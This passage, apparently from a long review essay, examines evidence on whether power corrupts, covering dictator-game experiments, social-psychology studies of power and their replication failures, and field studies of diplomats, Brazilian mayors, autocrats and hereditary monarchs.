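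Cox and colleagues explain the difference by reciprocity. When the fund starts empty, every contribution is a gift that leaves the king better off than he was at the start, but when it starts full, every withdrawal leaves him worse off, so he feels less generous. But if kings were repaying kindness, they should have been kinder to generous groups than to selfish ones, and Cox and colleagues found no significant relationship between the other players' choices and the last player's. Kings may instead find it harder to take money that somebody else has given up than money that never belonged to anyone.

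The size of the difference is uncertain too. Cox and colleagues saw a striking gap between the two king games, then doubled the number of groups to 19 in each to check that it wasn't a fluke. The extra data help, but deciding to collect more after seeing an interesting result makes the usual significance tests less reliable.

In both versions, the three players who moved first also cooperated less under a king than among equals. They held back before the king had done anything, much as Olson's villagers plant little when they expect to lose the harvest. A king who would have taken nothing would also have suffered, because he had no way to convince the others of that before they chose.

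### More followers and more to take

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) examines whether people who are already unchecked behave worse when they get more power. The experiments used variants of the dictator game in which a leader's power depended on how many followers he had and how many options he could choose from. In every version, the followers had no way to respond.

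The first study recruited 478 business students and chose 162 of them at random as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision that affected one or three other students in the same room. Some leaders had three options, and others had a fourth that was much more profitable. Payoffs were in points, with 100 points worth $5.60.

| Option | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
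|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Prosocial | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very antisocial (some leaders only) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

The estimated chance that a leader chose an antisocial option was 39 percent for the weakest leaders, who had one follower and three options. It rose to 61 percent with two more followers, 59 percent with a fourth option, and 78 percent with both.

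Bendahan and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A leader gains a fixed amount for each extra unit he takes, but each unit beyond what the social norm allows also causes him psychological discomfort. He breaks the norm if the gain outweighs this discomfort. They assume that power reduces the discomfort, which is a version of the changed-person explanation.

But a leader could behave the same way without any change in his conscience. One leader might refuse to take more than 40 points from anyone. He would reject the antisocial option with one follower, who would lose 60 points, but accept it with three, who would lose only 20 each. Another leader might put up with the guilt for 100 points but not for 50. He would behave well with three options and badly with four, because the fourth gives him 150 points more than the default.

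Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that harm spread over more people may have seemed less serious to the leaders, and they compare this to officials who steal a small amount from each taxpayer. They kept the followers' total loss constant because a leader who took the same amount from each of three people would also have gained more, and the effect of having more followers would have been mixed with the effect of gaining more money. As a better test, they propose keeping a leader's options towards one follower fixed, giving him additional followers and options elsewhere, and seeing whether he treats the first follower differently. If he did, the changed-person explanation would have much stronger support.

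### Leaders who broke their own rule

The second study tested whether leaders would violate a norm they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said which option a responsible leader should choose. About 81 percent named the default, 16 percent the prosocial option and 3 percent the antisocial one. Bendahan and colleagues told everyone the results and appointed leaders at random. The final sample was 240 students, of whom 168 led.

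Each leader made fifteen decisions in three stages of five. All leaders began with one follower and three options. This stayed the same for 96 leaders, while the other 72 received two more followers in the second stage and a very antisocial option in the third. The stakes were fairly high for an experiment with students, since leaders earned 59 dollars on average and some earned as much as 98.

Among leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option beforehand, 47 percent of those with low power and 19 percent of those with high power never chose it in the last two stages. Many of the others chose it only occasionally, but about half of the high-power leaders chose an antisocial option at least half the time, compared with a fifth of the low-power leaders.

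The estimated chance that a high-power leader would choose antisocially in all five rounds was 20 percent in the first stage, 25 percent in the second and 39 percent in the third. For low-power leaders it stayed between 13 and 15 percent. The clearest rise came in the third stage, when leaders got the more profitable option. The rise in the second stage, after they got more followers, was small enough that it might have been chance.

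Bendahan and colleagues describe this as corruption growing over time, but the low-power leaders also had complete control over a follower's pay for all fifteen rounds, and they didn't become more corrupt. Time alone was therefore not enough to corrupt people, at least within one session. Increasing their power did corrupt them, and in this design it also increased their temptation.

The students had filled in a personality questionnaire weeks before, which included a measure of honesty. Leaders who scored one standard deviation higher on honesty started with a level of antisocial choices about a third of a standard deviation lower. But honesty did not significantly reduce the effect of power on the later increase in these choices, so Bendahan and colleagues conclude that it did not protect leaders from corruption. This is correct about the increase, but honest leaders still took less on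 average in the last stage, when the correlation between honesty and antisocial choices was −0.22, compared with −0.30 in the first. With only 72 high-power leaders, the study could also have missed a modest protective effect.

Power itself had a larger and more consistent effect. Its standardised effect on the increase in antisocial choices was 0.54 in a model with only power, sex and age. When Bendahan and colleagues added personality, intelligence, hormones and their interactions with power, the effect fell to 0.30 but remained statistically significant.

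Bendahan and colleagues also measured testosterone in the students' saliva. Power increased antisocial choices in leaders with low and high testosterone, but the estimated effect was more than twice as large in those with high levels. Mead (2018) built on this finding, proposing that power makes people with high testosterone more narcissistic.

The hormone result is much weaker evidence than the effect of power. The study assigned power at random but only measured testosterone, which may be correlated with other traits that it didn't measure. Men had on average more than five times as much testosterone as women, so comparing high and low levels mostly meant comparing men with women. The analysis adjusted for sex, but the effects of two such closely related variables are hard to separate in a sample of 168. The interaction was also one of many relationships in a large statistical model. It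 would need to be replicated in a separate study before anyone used it to choose leaders.

### What chance assignment can and cannot settle

These experiments come close to what Sturm and Antonakis asked for, because they use real money and assign power by chance. Differences between people who seek power and people who don't therefore can't explain why kings left their groups poorer than equals did, or why high-power leaders broke their own rule more often than low-power ones. Fear of losing power can't explain these results either, because no follower could depose a leader and Hoeft and Mill's punishers kept their positions for the whole game.

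Selection can still matter outside the laboratory. Thirteen of the 67 high-power leaders who had rejected the antisocial option beforehand never chose it in the last two stages. If such people rarely apply for powerful posts, or lose to rivals who are willing to cheat, officials as a group will behave worse than these randomly chosen students, but they will behave better if voters and employers recognise and prefer such people.

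The small stakes are hard to interpret. A few dollars are a weak temptation compared with a national treasury, which suggests that real power would corrupt more people. But taking a few dollars from a fellow student also does little harm, and many people willing to do that would refuse to ruin a family. Anonymity spares the leader shame, but it also prevents him from hearing excuses, flattery or appeals for mercy from the people he affects.

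Experimenters also give their subjects a kind of permission, since a student who picks the fourth item on a printed list is choosing something a researcher offered him, not breaking a law or betraying a colleague. He cannot add a fifth item, abolish the list or stay in charge when the session ends. Bendahan and colleagues note that most real leaders consider whether they will be caught, and recommend adding that risk to future games.

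Nearly all the evidence on unchecked power here comes from students. The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' second study were 21 years old on average, and their power ended the same day. Fifteen decisions in one sitting can show how people use an opportunity, but not how years of deference from others change their feelings and judgement, which psychologists have tried to study in other ways.

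## Experiments on the person: does holding power change how people feel and judge?

In 1972 the American psychologist David Kipnis published an experiment on how power affects a manager's opinion of the people he manages. He put 28 business students in charge of workers in a simulated company. Some could raise or cut a worker's pay or transfer him to another job, while the rest could only try to persuade him to work harder. The workers were fictitious and Kipnis had fixed their output in advance, so the managers with these powers had no more reason to complain than the others.

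MacLellan (2013), in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, gives the main results. The managers with powers tried to influence their workers 198 times and used persuasion in only 32 of those attempts (16 percent). Kipnis had authorised them to use pay, so this doesn't show that power corrupted them. Their opinions of the workers are more informative. They rated their workers lower than the managers without powers did, and those who made the most attempts to influence their workers valued them least. Managers without powers were almost three times as likely to say that the workers made an effort because they wanted to. Afterwards, 79 percent of the managers without powers were willing to meet a worker for a coffee or a coke, compared with 35 percent of those with powers. If the groups were equal in size, these percentages represent 11 people and 5 people.

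A manager could come to think less of his workers in this way without becoming any greedier. If he offers a raise and the worker then does well, he will probably credit the raise, and he never finds out whether the worker would have done well anyway. A manager who can only ask for effort sees goodwill whenever people comply, but one who can pay or punish can always attribute their compliance to the reward or the threat. A dictator has the same difficulty telling whether applause is sincere.

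MacLellan could find no published replication of Kipnis's 1972 experiment, so he ran a pilot with seven students. He reported that the four with powers used them in only one of twelve attempts, and suggested that managers had become less willing to use power since 1972. But he counted only threats of punishment. All four students had offered their workers a two-dollar raise, which is also a use of power. The pilot was too small to be conclusive, and Kipnis's experiment was not large either.

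### From rewards to disinhibition

Keltner and colleagues proposed a more general mechanism in 2003. Their approach-inhibition theory assumes that two systems regulate behaviour. The approach system makes people go after food, money, praise and other rewards. The inhibition system makes them stop and look for danger when someone might hurt or punish them.

According to the theory, the rewards and freedom of power activate the approach system. Powerful people feel better, notice opportunities more than threats, judge other people quickly and come to see them as means to their own ends. They then act on their impulses more readily, including impulses that others consider rude. People without power have a more active inhibition system, so they watch the powerful closely and hold themselves back. Keltner and colleagues add that accountability and unstable power alter these effects. A manager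 who may have to explain himself, or who may soon lose his job, faces threats again.

The theory predicts that power makes people less inhibited, which need not make them immoral. *From power to action* (Galinsky, 2003) tested whether power makes people act. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* (2017) describes one of the experiments, in which 66 people wrote about a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. Each then worked at a task while a fan blew annoyingly in their face. About two thirds of those who had written about having power, and far fewer of the others, pushed the fan aside, which breaks no cooperative norm.

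Another experiment measured behaviour closer to selfishness. Keltner and a colleague put people in groups of three, chose one at random to rate the other two, and brought in a plate of cookies. The raters were more likely to take the last cookie, and they ate with their mouths open and dropped crumbs. The study is now a standard illustration of what power does to people, but the 2003 theory paper cited it as an unpublished manuscript.

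### Giving people power in a laboratory

Psychologists have mostly used three methods to make people powerful. Some assign people a role, such as a manager who evaluates a worker or divides up a reward. Others ask people to recall an episode in which they had power, as in the fan experiment. Others give people puzzles containing words such as "authority", which are supposed to make them think of power without noticing.

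An assigned role is the strongest of these methods if the person controls something, or believes he does. Recall is weaker because it can only make people feel more powerful. A cleaner who spends five minutes writing about a summer when she ran a children's camp gains no control over anyone. Word prompts are weaker still, because they may bring power to mind without making anyone feel powerful.

But recall has one advantage for testing the changed-person explanation. It removes no real constraint, so any effect it has on behaviour must come from the person's state of mind. It is hard to know which state of mind, because remembering a time in charge may make people feel competent or cheerful as well as powerful, or let them guess what the researcher hopes to see. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, raise this last objection against both recall and assigned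 roles.

The best-known use of recall concerns perspective-taking, or considering how things look to someone else. In 2006 Galinsky and three colleagues asked people to recall having power or being under someone else's, and then to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. Those who had recalled having power more often drew it to read correctly from their own point of view rather than to someone facing them. In another of the 2006 experiments, people imagined sending a colleague an email that praised a terrible restaurant, and predicted whether the colleague would notice the sarcasm. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to assume that he would, though he had no way of knowing that the meal was bad.

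### How the findings have held up

These results have not replicated well. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2006 work and records it as failed. That attempt used the email task and was part of Many Labs 3, a project in which about twenty research groups ran the same set of experiments. The original study found a large difference between the groups, 0.77 standard deviations, but the true value could have been anywhere from 0.12 to 1.41. Among nearly 3,000 people in the replication, the difference was 0.03, and the data ruled out anything much above 0.10.

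Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead experiment in person and adapted it for online samples in the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. Across all the samples the odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 means no difference. The margin of error ran from 0.55 to 1.33, so a modest effect could still exist, which makes this result less damaging than the Many Labs one.

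In defence of the recall method, the psychologist Joris Lammers and his colleagues suggested that replications fail in groups of people who struggle to think of a time they had power. They found that recalling power affected people more when the memory came easily. This held whether they measured ease or manipulated it, so it isn't only a difference between kinds of people. Difficulty with recall could explain a weaker effect in students with little experience of being in charge. But if a technique works only under conditions that researchers identify after it fails, its earlier successes also become harder to interpret.

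A similar dispute followed a replication that compared power over others with freedom from other people's power. The replication found that neither affected readiness to act, and it only partly reproduced the effects on stereotyping. A reply, *Social and Personal Power*, attributed the missing effect on action to a change in the instructions and the weak results on stereotyping to an unreliable measure. Such details can matter, but an effect that disappears when the instructions change is unlikely to explain much of how presidents behave.

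Power posing, the practice of adopting an expansive posture to feel powerful, did worse. Researchers who had expected it to work described an experiment, in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, in which it increased neither risk-taking nor dominance. People in expansive postures reported feeling slightly less powerful than the other participants.

Fraud has also damaged the field. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel, who fabricated data in dozens of papers, co-authored several papers on power. One of them reported in 2010 that people who felt powerful judged others strictly for offences such as cheating on taxes while excusing themselves. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, a set of reading notes posted on a forum, warns readers about Stapel's name on that paper but adds that, according to its lead author, Lammers, the investigating committee cleared it. The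 finding still needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

The analysis led by Tyler Sabey, covering more than 400 studies, is more favourable, finding that power does change how people feel. Pooling studies reduces the noise in small samples. But if journals mostly published experiments that found an effect, the pooled average will be too high, and large replications are better evidence on any particular effect.

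### Are the powerful unusual, or the powerless?

Even an effect that replicates may not be caused by having power. The fan experiment compared people who remembered having power with people who remembered being under someone else's power. It had no group in an ordinary state of mind, so the difference could have arisen because having power made people bolder or because feeling powerless made the others timid.

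Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, checked how common this problem was. Of the 399 studies they collected from 153 articles, 64 percent compared only high power with low power, and just 17 percent compared both with a control group. In more than half of the studies with no control group, the researchers still attributed the result to high power. They attributed it to low power in only 6 percent of those studies.

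This matters for the claim that power corrupts. If powerless people are unusually attentive because they have to be, a person who is promoted may simply return to normal. His former equals might still resent the change, but ordinary people, who are neither bosses nor servants, would already behave much as the powerful do.

The missing control group can also hide effects. Schaerer and colleagues argue that any unequal relationship encourages people to think about what they can get out of each other. In their experiments, high-power people acted more than low-power people, but both groups treated others as tools to the same extent. Researchers who compared only these two groups might have concluded that power has no effect on how people treat others.

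### Entitlement and moral reasoning

Mead, Baumeister and colleagues, in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*, used a better comparison. They told about 200 people that they had earned the top score on leadership tests. Half then learned that they would be the boss in a group task, with the right to instruct and evaluate subordinates and to divide the money. The rest learned that everyone in the group would have equal control and equal pay. While waiting for the task, which never took place, participants filled in questionnaires about narcissism and their willingness to misuse power.

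Mead and colleagues tested whether power makes people feel superior or feel entitled to special treatment. They found no clear effect on feelings of superiority. Among people with high testosterone, bosses scored higher on entitlement and exploitation than those with equal control, but power made no difference among people with low testosterone. Unlike Bendahan and colleagues, they compared each person's testosterone with that of others of the same sex.

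The evidence is fragile. The claim requires power to have a larger effect on people with high testosterone, and the test of that difference gave a p-value of 0.091. If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce one at least this large about nine times in a hundred. Finding an effect in one group and not in the other is no substitute for that test. The corresponding test for willingness to misuse power was significant, at 0.039, but it measured agreement with statements, such as one excusing bosses who take credit for a subordinate's idea, rather than actual misuse. The bosses also believed that their test scores had won them the job, so they may have felt entitled because they thought they had earned their power. Someone who inherits power, such as a king, might feel less entitled, though there is little historical reason to expect this.

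Giurge and colleagues paid their participants according to what they chose. They used Bendahan and colleagues' game, again with one or three followers and three or four options. The leaders learned their role and options, then answered questions about three moral dilemmas unrelated to the game before making their choice. One dilemma asked whether a doctor should give a fatal dose of painkillers to a patient in pain. The leaders rated the importance of different considerations, and the researchers calculated how much weight each leader gave to principles such as justice and the common good.

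Leaders with three followers gave these principles about half a standard deviation less weight than leaders with one did. If this holds up, it is good evidence for the changed-person explanation, because the leaders had nothing to gain from how they reasoned about the doctor. Having a fourth option did not significantly affect their reasoning, but it did affect how much money they took.

| Leader's power | Antisocial choices, Giurge and colleagues | Estimated chance of one, Bendahan and colleagues |
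|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 10 of 42 (24%) | 39% |
| Three followers, three options | 9 of 34 (26%) | 61% |
| One follower, four options | 23 of 43 (53%) | 59% |
| Three followers, four options | 14 of 30 (47%) | 78% |

The fourth option roughly doubled selfish choices, as one would expect from a more profitable temptation. Having more followers made almost no difference, although it had made a large one in the earlier experiment. The disagreement may be due to chance, since Giurge and colleagues had only 149 leaders. Thinking about moral dilemmas just before choosing may also have made some leaders more careful.

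So having more followers changed how leaders reasoned but not what they took, while having more options changed only what they took. Giurge and colleagues suggest that power also led to selfishness through weaker moral reasoning, but their evidence for this is poor. The link depended on which participants and control variables they included. They also scored self-interest as 1 for the default choice and 2 for the prosocial choice, so a leader who gave up money to help his followers counted as more selfish than one who did not.

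Trevor Foulk, a management researcher, studied the question in workplaces. He describes on the LSE's blog an experiment that made 108 managers feel powerful on half of ten workdays. Carrier Management (2018) reports that the managers treated other people worse as a result, and also felt that others were treating them worse. The second finding suggests that power makes people quicker to take offence, which could lead them to punish subordinates who have done nothing wrong. But the managers reported on their own behaviour, and they may have partly guessed the experiment's purpose.

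### When power makes people more responsible

Sturm and Antonakis observe that power usually makes people feel entitled but does not predictably have bad consequences. This is partly because people want different things from power. In a 2001 experiment by Serena Chen and two colleagues, participants divided work between themselves and people who were absent. Those who tended to expect something back in relationships used power to give more of the work to others, while those who thought more about other people's needs took more of it themselves.

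Moral identity, or how central being a moral person is to someone's self-image, has a similar effect. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, found that feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour in people with a weak moral identity and with less in people with a strong one. In their laboratory study, students could take points from a shared pool that would run out if everyone took too many. The result for people with a strong moral identity is the opposite of what Acton's maxim predicts. But the study asked participants to recall having power, and any doubts about that method apply to this result as much as to findings that power makes people selfish.

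Power may also improve people's attention to subordinates. Overbeck and Park (2001) assigned some people to act as professors and others as students, and had them exchange emails about a meeting. The professors later remembered more of the details than the students did. Overbeck and Park suggested that people in charge feel more responsible for how an interaction goes. On this view, a professor who lumps her students into types may do so because she has so many, and would treat them as individuals if she had only three.

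Leigh Tost and Hana Johnson (2019) developed this idea in *The prosocial side of power*. They argued, with experimental support, that power over subordinates can make people feel responsible for them and more willing to act on their behalf. They studied people's position over subordinates rather than a general feeling of being powerful. This sense of responsibility may be why a new parent or ship's captain often becomes more careful. Handgraaf's finding that proposers treated completely powerless receivers better than slightly powerful ones fits this pattern.

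However, feeling responsible for people doesn't guarantee treating them well. An officer may worry about his soldiers and still think he deserves the dry tent. Acton's inquisitors were more dangerous because they believed they were responsible for other people's souls.

Respect from others also seems to matter. The Kellogg School of Management (2011) describes research by Galinsky and others in which people with power but low status treated others in more demeaning ways. The article suggests that this may help explain why American soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and how students playing guards behaved in the Stanford prison experiment of 1971. Those comparisons are speculative. The Stanford experiment had no high-status guards for comparison, and researchers have questioned its validity for other reasons. The laboratory result is still relevant to mass-mobilising leaders,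 who have both power and very high status. If low status causes much of the cruelty, such a leader should be less inclined to humiliate people than a despised prison guard, and his crimes would need another explanation.

Most of these findings agree with the approach-inhibition theory, but they make it even harder to tell whether power changes the person or loosens constraints on them. A person with strong moral commitments who becomes more generous when powerful may still have the same values as before.

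### Rich people and powerful people

Journalists often cite research on social class as evidence about power. In *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, Paul Piff and colleagues (2012) reported seven studies in which better-off people behaved worse. At road junctions in the San Francisco Bay Area, drivers of expensive-looking cars were more likely to cut in front of other drivers and to ignore a pedestrian waiting to cross. In the laboratory, people of higher class were more likely to lie about a dice score that could win them a prize. The traffic studies recorded real behaviour, but observers judged drivers' class by their cars, which is a rough measure.

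In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior in a field experiment*, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop (2021) tested the same idea in a Dutch city. They delivered envelopes addressed to someone else to rich and poor households, as if by mistake. Each envelope visibly contained either cash or a payment card that was useless to the finder. Rich households returned more of the envelopes than poor households did. After accounting for poor households' need for money and the strain of living without it, the researchers found no difference in how much the two groups cared about other people.

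This result doesn't refute everything Piff and colleagues found, since someone may drive aggressively and still return a stranger's letter. But it shows why a simple comparison of rich and poor can mislead. Twenty euros is a smaller temptation to a rich household than to a family that can't pay its electricity bill, so a rich person who returns the money may have given up less.

Wealth is a poor substitute for power because it mostly buys independence, such as the freedom to leave a bad job or refuse a favour. It gives a rich person control over others only when they depend on that person for something. A retired dentist with a large pension has nobody to order about, whereas a prison guard on a low wage decides when other people eat and wash. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* links antisocial tendencies such as aggression and exploitation to power over others rather than control over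 one's own life.

Wealth and power can also push conduct in opposite directions, because a rich person has less to gain from a small theft, while a newly powerful official can often steal far more than before. To learn how years of power affect people, researchers have to study those who have held office and what happened when someone began or stopped checking their work.

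## Officials and rulers: what happens when checks are absent, added or removed

Until 2002, a diplomat at the United Nations in New York could block a shop's entrance with his car and ignore the ticket, because diplomatic immunity protected him from any penalty. This gave him a small amount of unchecked power over parking. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over 18 million dollars. Then the State Department allowed the city to take the diplomatic plates off cars with three or more unpaid tickets. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used the city's records to see how officials from 149 countries behaved before and after the change.

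Unpaid violations fell by about 98 percent almost immediately, from an average of 0.90 per diplomat per month to 0.02. The table gives yearly figures for six missions and a corruption score for each home country, which combines surveys of experts and investors.

| Country | Corruption score (higher is worse) | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
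| Egypt | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Colombia | 0.61 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Norway | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The loosened-constraint explanation predicts this result when someone restores a check. Some diplomats may still have felt entitled to park wherever they liked, but the threat of losing their plates was enough to change their behaviour.

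That explanation does not easily account for the Norwegian diplomats, who left no unpaid tickets even though they could have parked anywhere for five years at no cost. Fisman and Miguel estimate that diplomats from a country as clean as Norway commit about 80 percent fewer violations than those from a country as corrupt as Nigeria. Even so, a country's corruption score was a poor guide to how its diplomats would park. Its simple correlation with tickets was only 0.18, and Colombia's diplomats behaved as well as Norway's.

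Fisman and Miguel found little sign that the Norwegians, or other diplomats, had reason to fear trouble at home over parking violations in New York. Their search of 504 European news outlets found just 25 stories about diplomats' parking in the city, most of them about the problem in general. Diplomats who broke the rules early in their posting did not leave sooner than others, and a former city commissioner said that missions rarely punished anyone for tickets. Ambassadors may still have disapproved quietly, but the evidence suggests that many officials kept to the norms of their home country when nobody would have punished them for breaking them.

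Those norms may have weakened with time. Diplomats collected more unpaid tickets the longer they stayed, and the proportional rise was steepest among those from the least corrupt countries, who started with very few. But they may instead have learned from colleagues that nothing happens to people who don't pay. The evidence that the rise differed between countries is also fragile, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with himself at other times.

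### Mayors in their last term

Brazilian mayors may serve no more than two terms in a row, so only those in their first term can run in the next election. In 2003 the federal government began auditing how towns chosen by lottery had spent federal money. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used the audit reports to measure how much each mayor had misappropriated.

Mayors who could still win re-election misappropriated 27 percent less than those who could not, which means that mayors in their last term took about 37 percent more. An earlier draft, *Electoral Accountability and Corruption in Local Governments* (Ferraz and Finan, 2007), put this second figure at 57 percent, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

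The towns were chosen for audit by lottery, but mayors were not randomly assigned to a second and final term. Second-term mayors had won twice, so voters may already have removed the worst of their group, in which case the comparison understates the effect of losing the check. But these mayors had also held office for longer, and four years of power might have changed them or taught them how to steal. Ferraz and Finan tried to address this by comparing them with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and by adjusting for earlier political experience. These comparisons make ability or practice a less likely explanation for the gap, but they can't account for the effect of four uninterrupted years in the same office.

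Elections restrain a mayor only if voters punish theft when they learn of it. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2006) compared towns that auditors happened to visit before an election with towns they visited afterwards, and found that publishing the audit results significantly affected whether corrupt mayors were re-elected.

Ferraz and Finan report that the prospect of re-election did more to reduce corruption in towns where courts were less likely to punish a corrupt mayor. This makes sense, because a mayor who already fears prison has less need of another reason to be honest. The effect was also larger where people had less access to information, which is more surprising, since voters can't punish what they don't know about. Perhaps a last-term mayor in such a town had nothing to fear, while a first-term mayor still worried that word would get out.

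### Who wants to be an official

Both studies compare people who already hold office. Corrupt countries might have corrupt officials partly because dishonest people apply for the jobs, and two experiments with students suggest that whether they do depends on the country.

Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, had Indian students roll a die many times in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. A total far above what chance would produce meant that a student had probably lied. Students with such totals were more likely to want a government job. Hanna and Wang also gave the task to government nurses, and those who seemed to cheat were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. So cheating in the game, even for small sums, seems to be related to dishonesty in office.

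In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the opposite among Danish students. Those who cheated in a dice game cared more about money and preferred the private sector, where they could earn more. Barfort and colleagues conclude that raising public salaries in Denmark would attract more dishonest applicants. In India, dishonest applicants may want public jobs for the bribes rather than the salary.

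Selection and loosened constraints can therefore reinforce each other, because opportunities to take more affect who applies. A bureaucracy's reputation for honesty keeps some dishonest people away. But these students only stated preferences, and many of them will never apply. Wanting an ordinary government job also has little in common with wanting to rule a country.

### When a ruler dies

Researchers cannot randomly assign rulers to countries, and countries often change rulers because of a crisis that would have changed their fortunes anyway. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying rulers who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of these deaths doesn't depend on the economy. They found 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 for which they could compare economic growth in the five years before and after. They left out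 assassinations, which may be more likely when a country is already in trouble.

Growth changed more after these deaths than at other times in the same countries. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect when a democratic leader died. Among autocrats, a ruler one standard deviation better than average added about 2.1 percentage points to annual growth. In Mozambique, for example, the economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land. After he died in 1986, his successor moved towards markets and peace with the insurgents, and growth averaged 2.4 percent a year. The effect was strongest under autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature.

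One case like Mozambique could be a coincidence, so Jones and Olken rely on the whole set of leaders' deaths. They also checked that growth did not predict when leaders would die, and that nothing unusual happened to growth five or six years before the deaths.

These results measure how much difference a ruler makes. They don't show that unchecked rulers are worse. Across all 57 deaths, growth on average neither rose nor fell, so a new ruler could be better or worse for the economy than the old one. Jones and Olken also tested Acton's claim directly. If power corrupts people more the longer they hold it, an economy should recover more when a long-serving ruler dies than when a new one does. They found no such pattern. This is only weak evidence against the idea that rulers get steadily worse in office, because 57 deaths are few and growth is a crude measure of corruption, since an economy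 can boom while its ruler tortures his opponents.

In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) asked how far anyone can tell which rulers affected growth. They treated the problem like judging a teacher by her pupils' test scores, which also depend on luck and on the school. They could distinguish a leader's effect on growth from zero for only about 45 of the roughly 650 leaders who had served at least three years. Average growth during a leader's time in office, the figure that supporters usually quote, was a worse guide to that leader's effect than assuming that all leaders were equally good. Seretse Khama of Botswana had the largest positive effect.

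Easterly and Pennings disagree with Jones and Olken less than it first appears. They also found that the quality of leaders varies more in autocracies, but growth there is so erratic that autocrats were no more likely than democrats to stand out. The published version, *Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings 2025), softens this to "not much more likely". Benevolent dictators may exist, but citizens will struggle to recognise one even after he has ruled for a decade.

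Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, raised a different worry, that a sudden death disrupts a government no matter who comes next. Jones and Olken had tried to limit this problem by excluding the year of the death, and in some tests the next two years as well. Berry and Fowler instead used all leaders, and tested whether growth matched their real terms of office better than the same terms in random order. This comparison is needed because leaders can seem important when they are not. Even when the terms of American mayors were shuffled, mayors appeared to explain 61 percent of the variation in city employment. For world leaders, growth matched the real terms better than the shuffled ones, and leaders again mattered more in autocracies.

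### Kings by birth

Hereditary kings, unlike most autocrats, did not have to compete for power. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) studies 339 European monarchs in 13 states between about 1000 and 1800, using old ratings of each monarch's intellectual ability. These ratings could be biased, because a historian may call a king clever only because his country did well.

They therefore used inbreeding. A king's inbreeding depended on marriages made before his birth, so neither his ambition nor events in his reign could affect it. Royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing the harm it did, and nobody could calculate the full extent of the damage from their family trees. Carlos II of Spain was the son of an uncle and niece, but so many of his other ancestors were also related that he was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister.

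More inbred monarchs were less able and performed worse. Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding to predict ability and found that a monarch one standard deviation more able expanded his territory by about 16 percent and the urban population under his rule by about 14 percent. But where parliaments or other institutions substantially limited the monarch, his ability made almost no difference, so these limits could protect a country from an incapable ruler but also restricted what a capable one could do.

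This study is about rulers' competence, which is different from cooperation, since a capable king may seize a neighbour's cities. It is still useful here because the rulers inherited their positions, which removes much of the selection problem. But countries with strong parliaments may also have been richer or had better officials, and either could have made the king matter less.

### Does a safe ruler repress less?

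Repression is closer than growth to what Acton had in mind. In *Personalization of Power and Repression in Dictatorships* (2020), Erica Frantz and three colleagues measured how far each dictator personally controlled his regime. Signs of such control include a leader making appointments himself, creating armed units outside the regular army and reducing the ruling party to approving his decisions. The measure varies by year, so it can show a dictator gaining control while in office. Frantz and colleagues found that repression rose as dictators gained more personal control.

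This is the most direct evidence that removing checks makes rulers behave worse, but rulers didn't gain personal control through accidents of health or birth, so something else could have caused both the control and the repression. For example, a dictator who discovers a plot may purge his colleagues, which increases his power, and arrest his opponents in the same month. Comparing a country with itself over time removes the influence of its geography or colonial past, but not the influence of events such as a plot.

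If fear were the main cause of repression, a ruler should become gentler once he is safe. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik offers a way to identify safe rulers. He distinguishes *contested* autocrats, whose allies can credibly threaten to remove them, from *established* autocrats, who have gained so much power that their allies no longer can. A contested autocrat becomes established by gradually taking more power. His allies could stop him by rebelling, but they may be killed if the rebellion fails, and they can't be sure how much power he has already taken. If they hesitate often enough, they lose the ability to stop him.

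Contested autocrats have good reason to worry about their colleagues. Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, about two thirds, while popular uprisings removed 32. Losing power can also be fatal. Jones and Olken looked at 1,108 national leaders since 1945, including democrats, and counted 28 who were assassinated and another 21 who died in coups. Hein Goemans (2008) found that most leaders who lost office by force suffered exile, prison or death, while few who left by normal procedures did.

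Yet established autocrats don't seem to be gentler than contested ones. Frantz and colleagues found that repression rose with a ruler's personal control, which is much the same thing that makes an autocrat established. A ruler who controls his army and party seems to use the opportunity to repress more.

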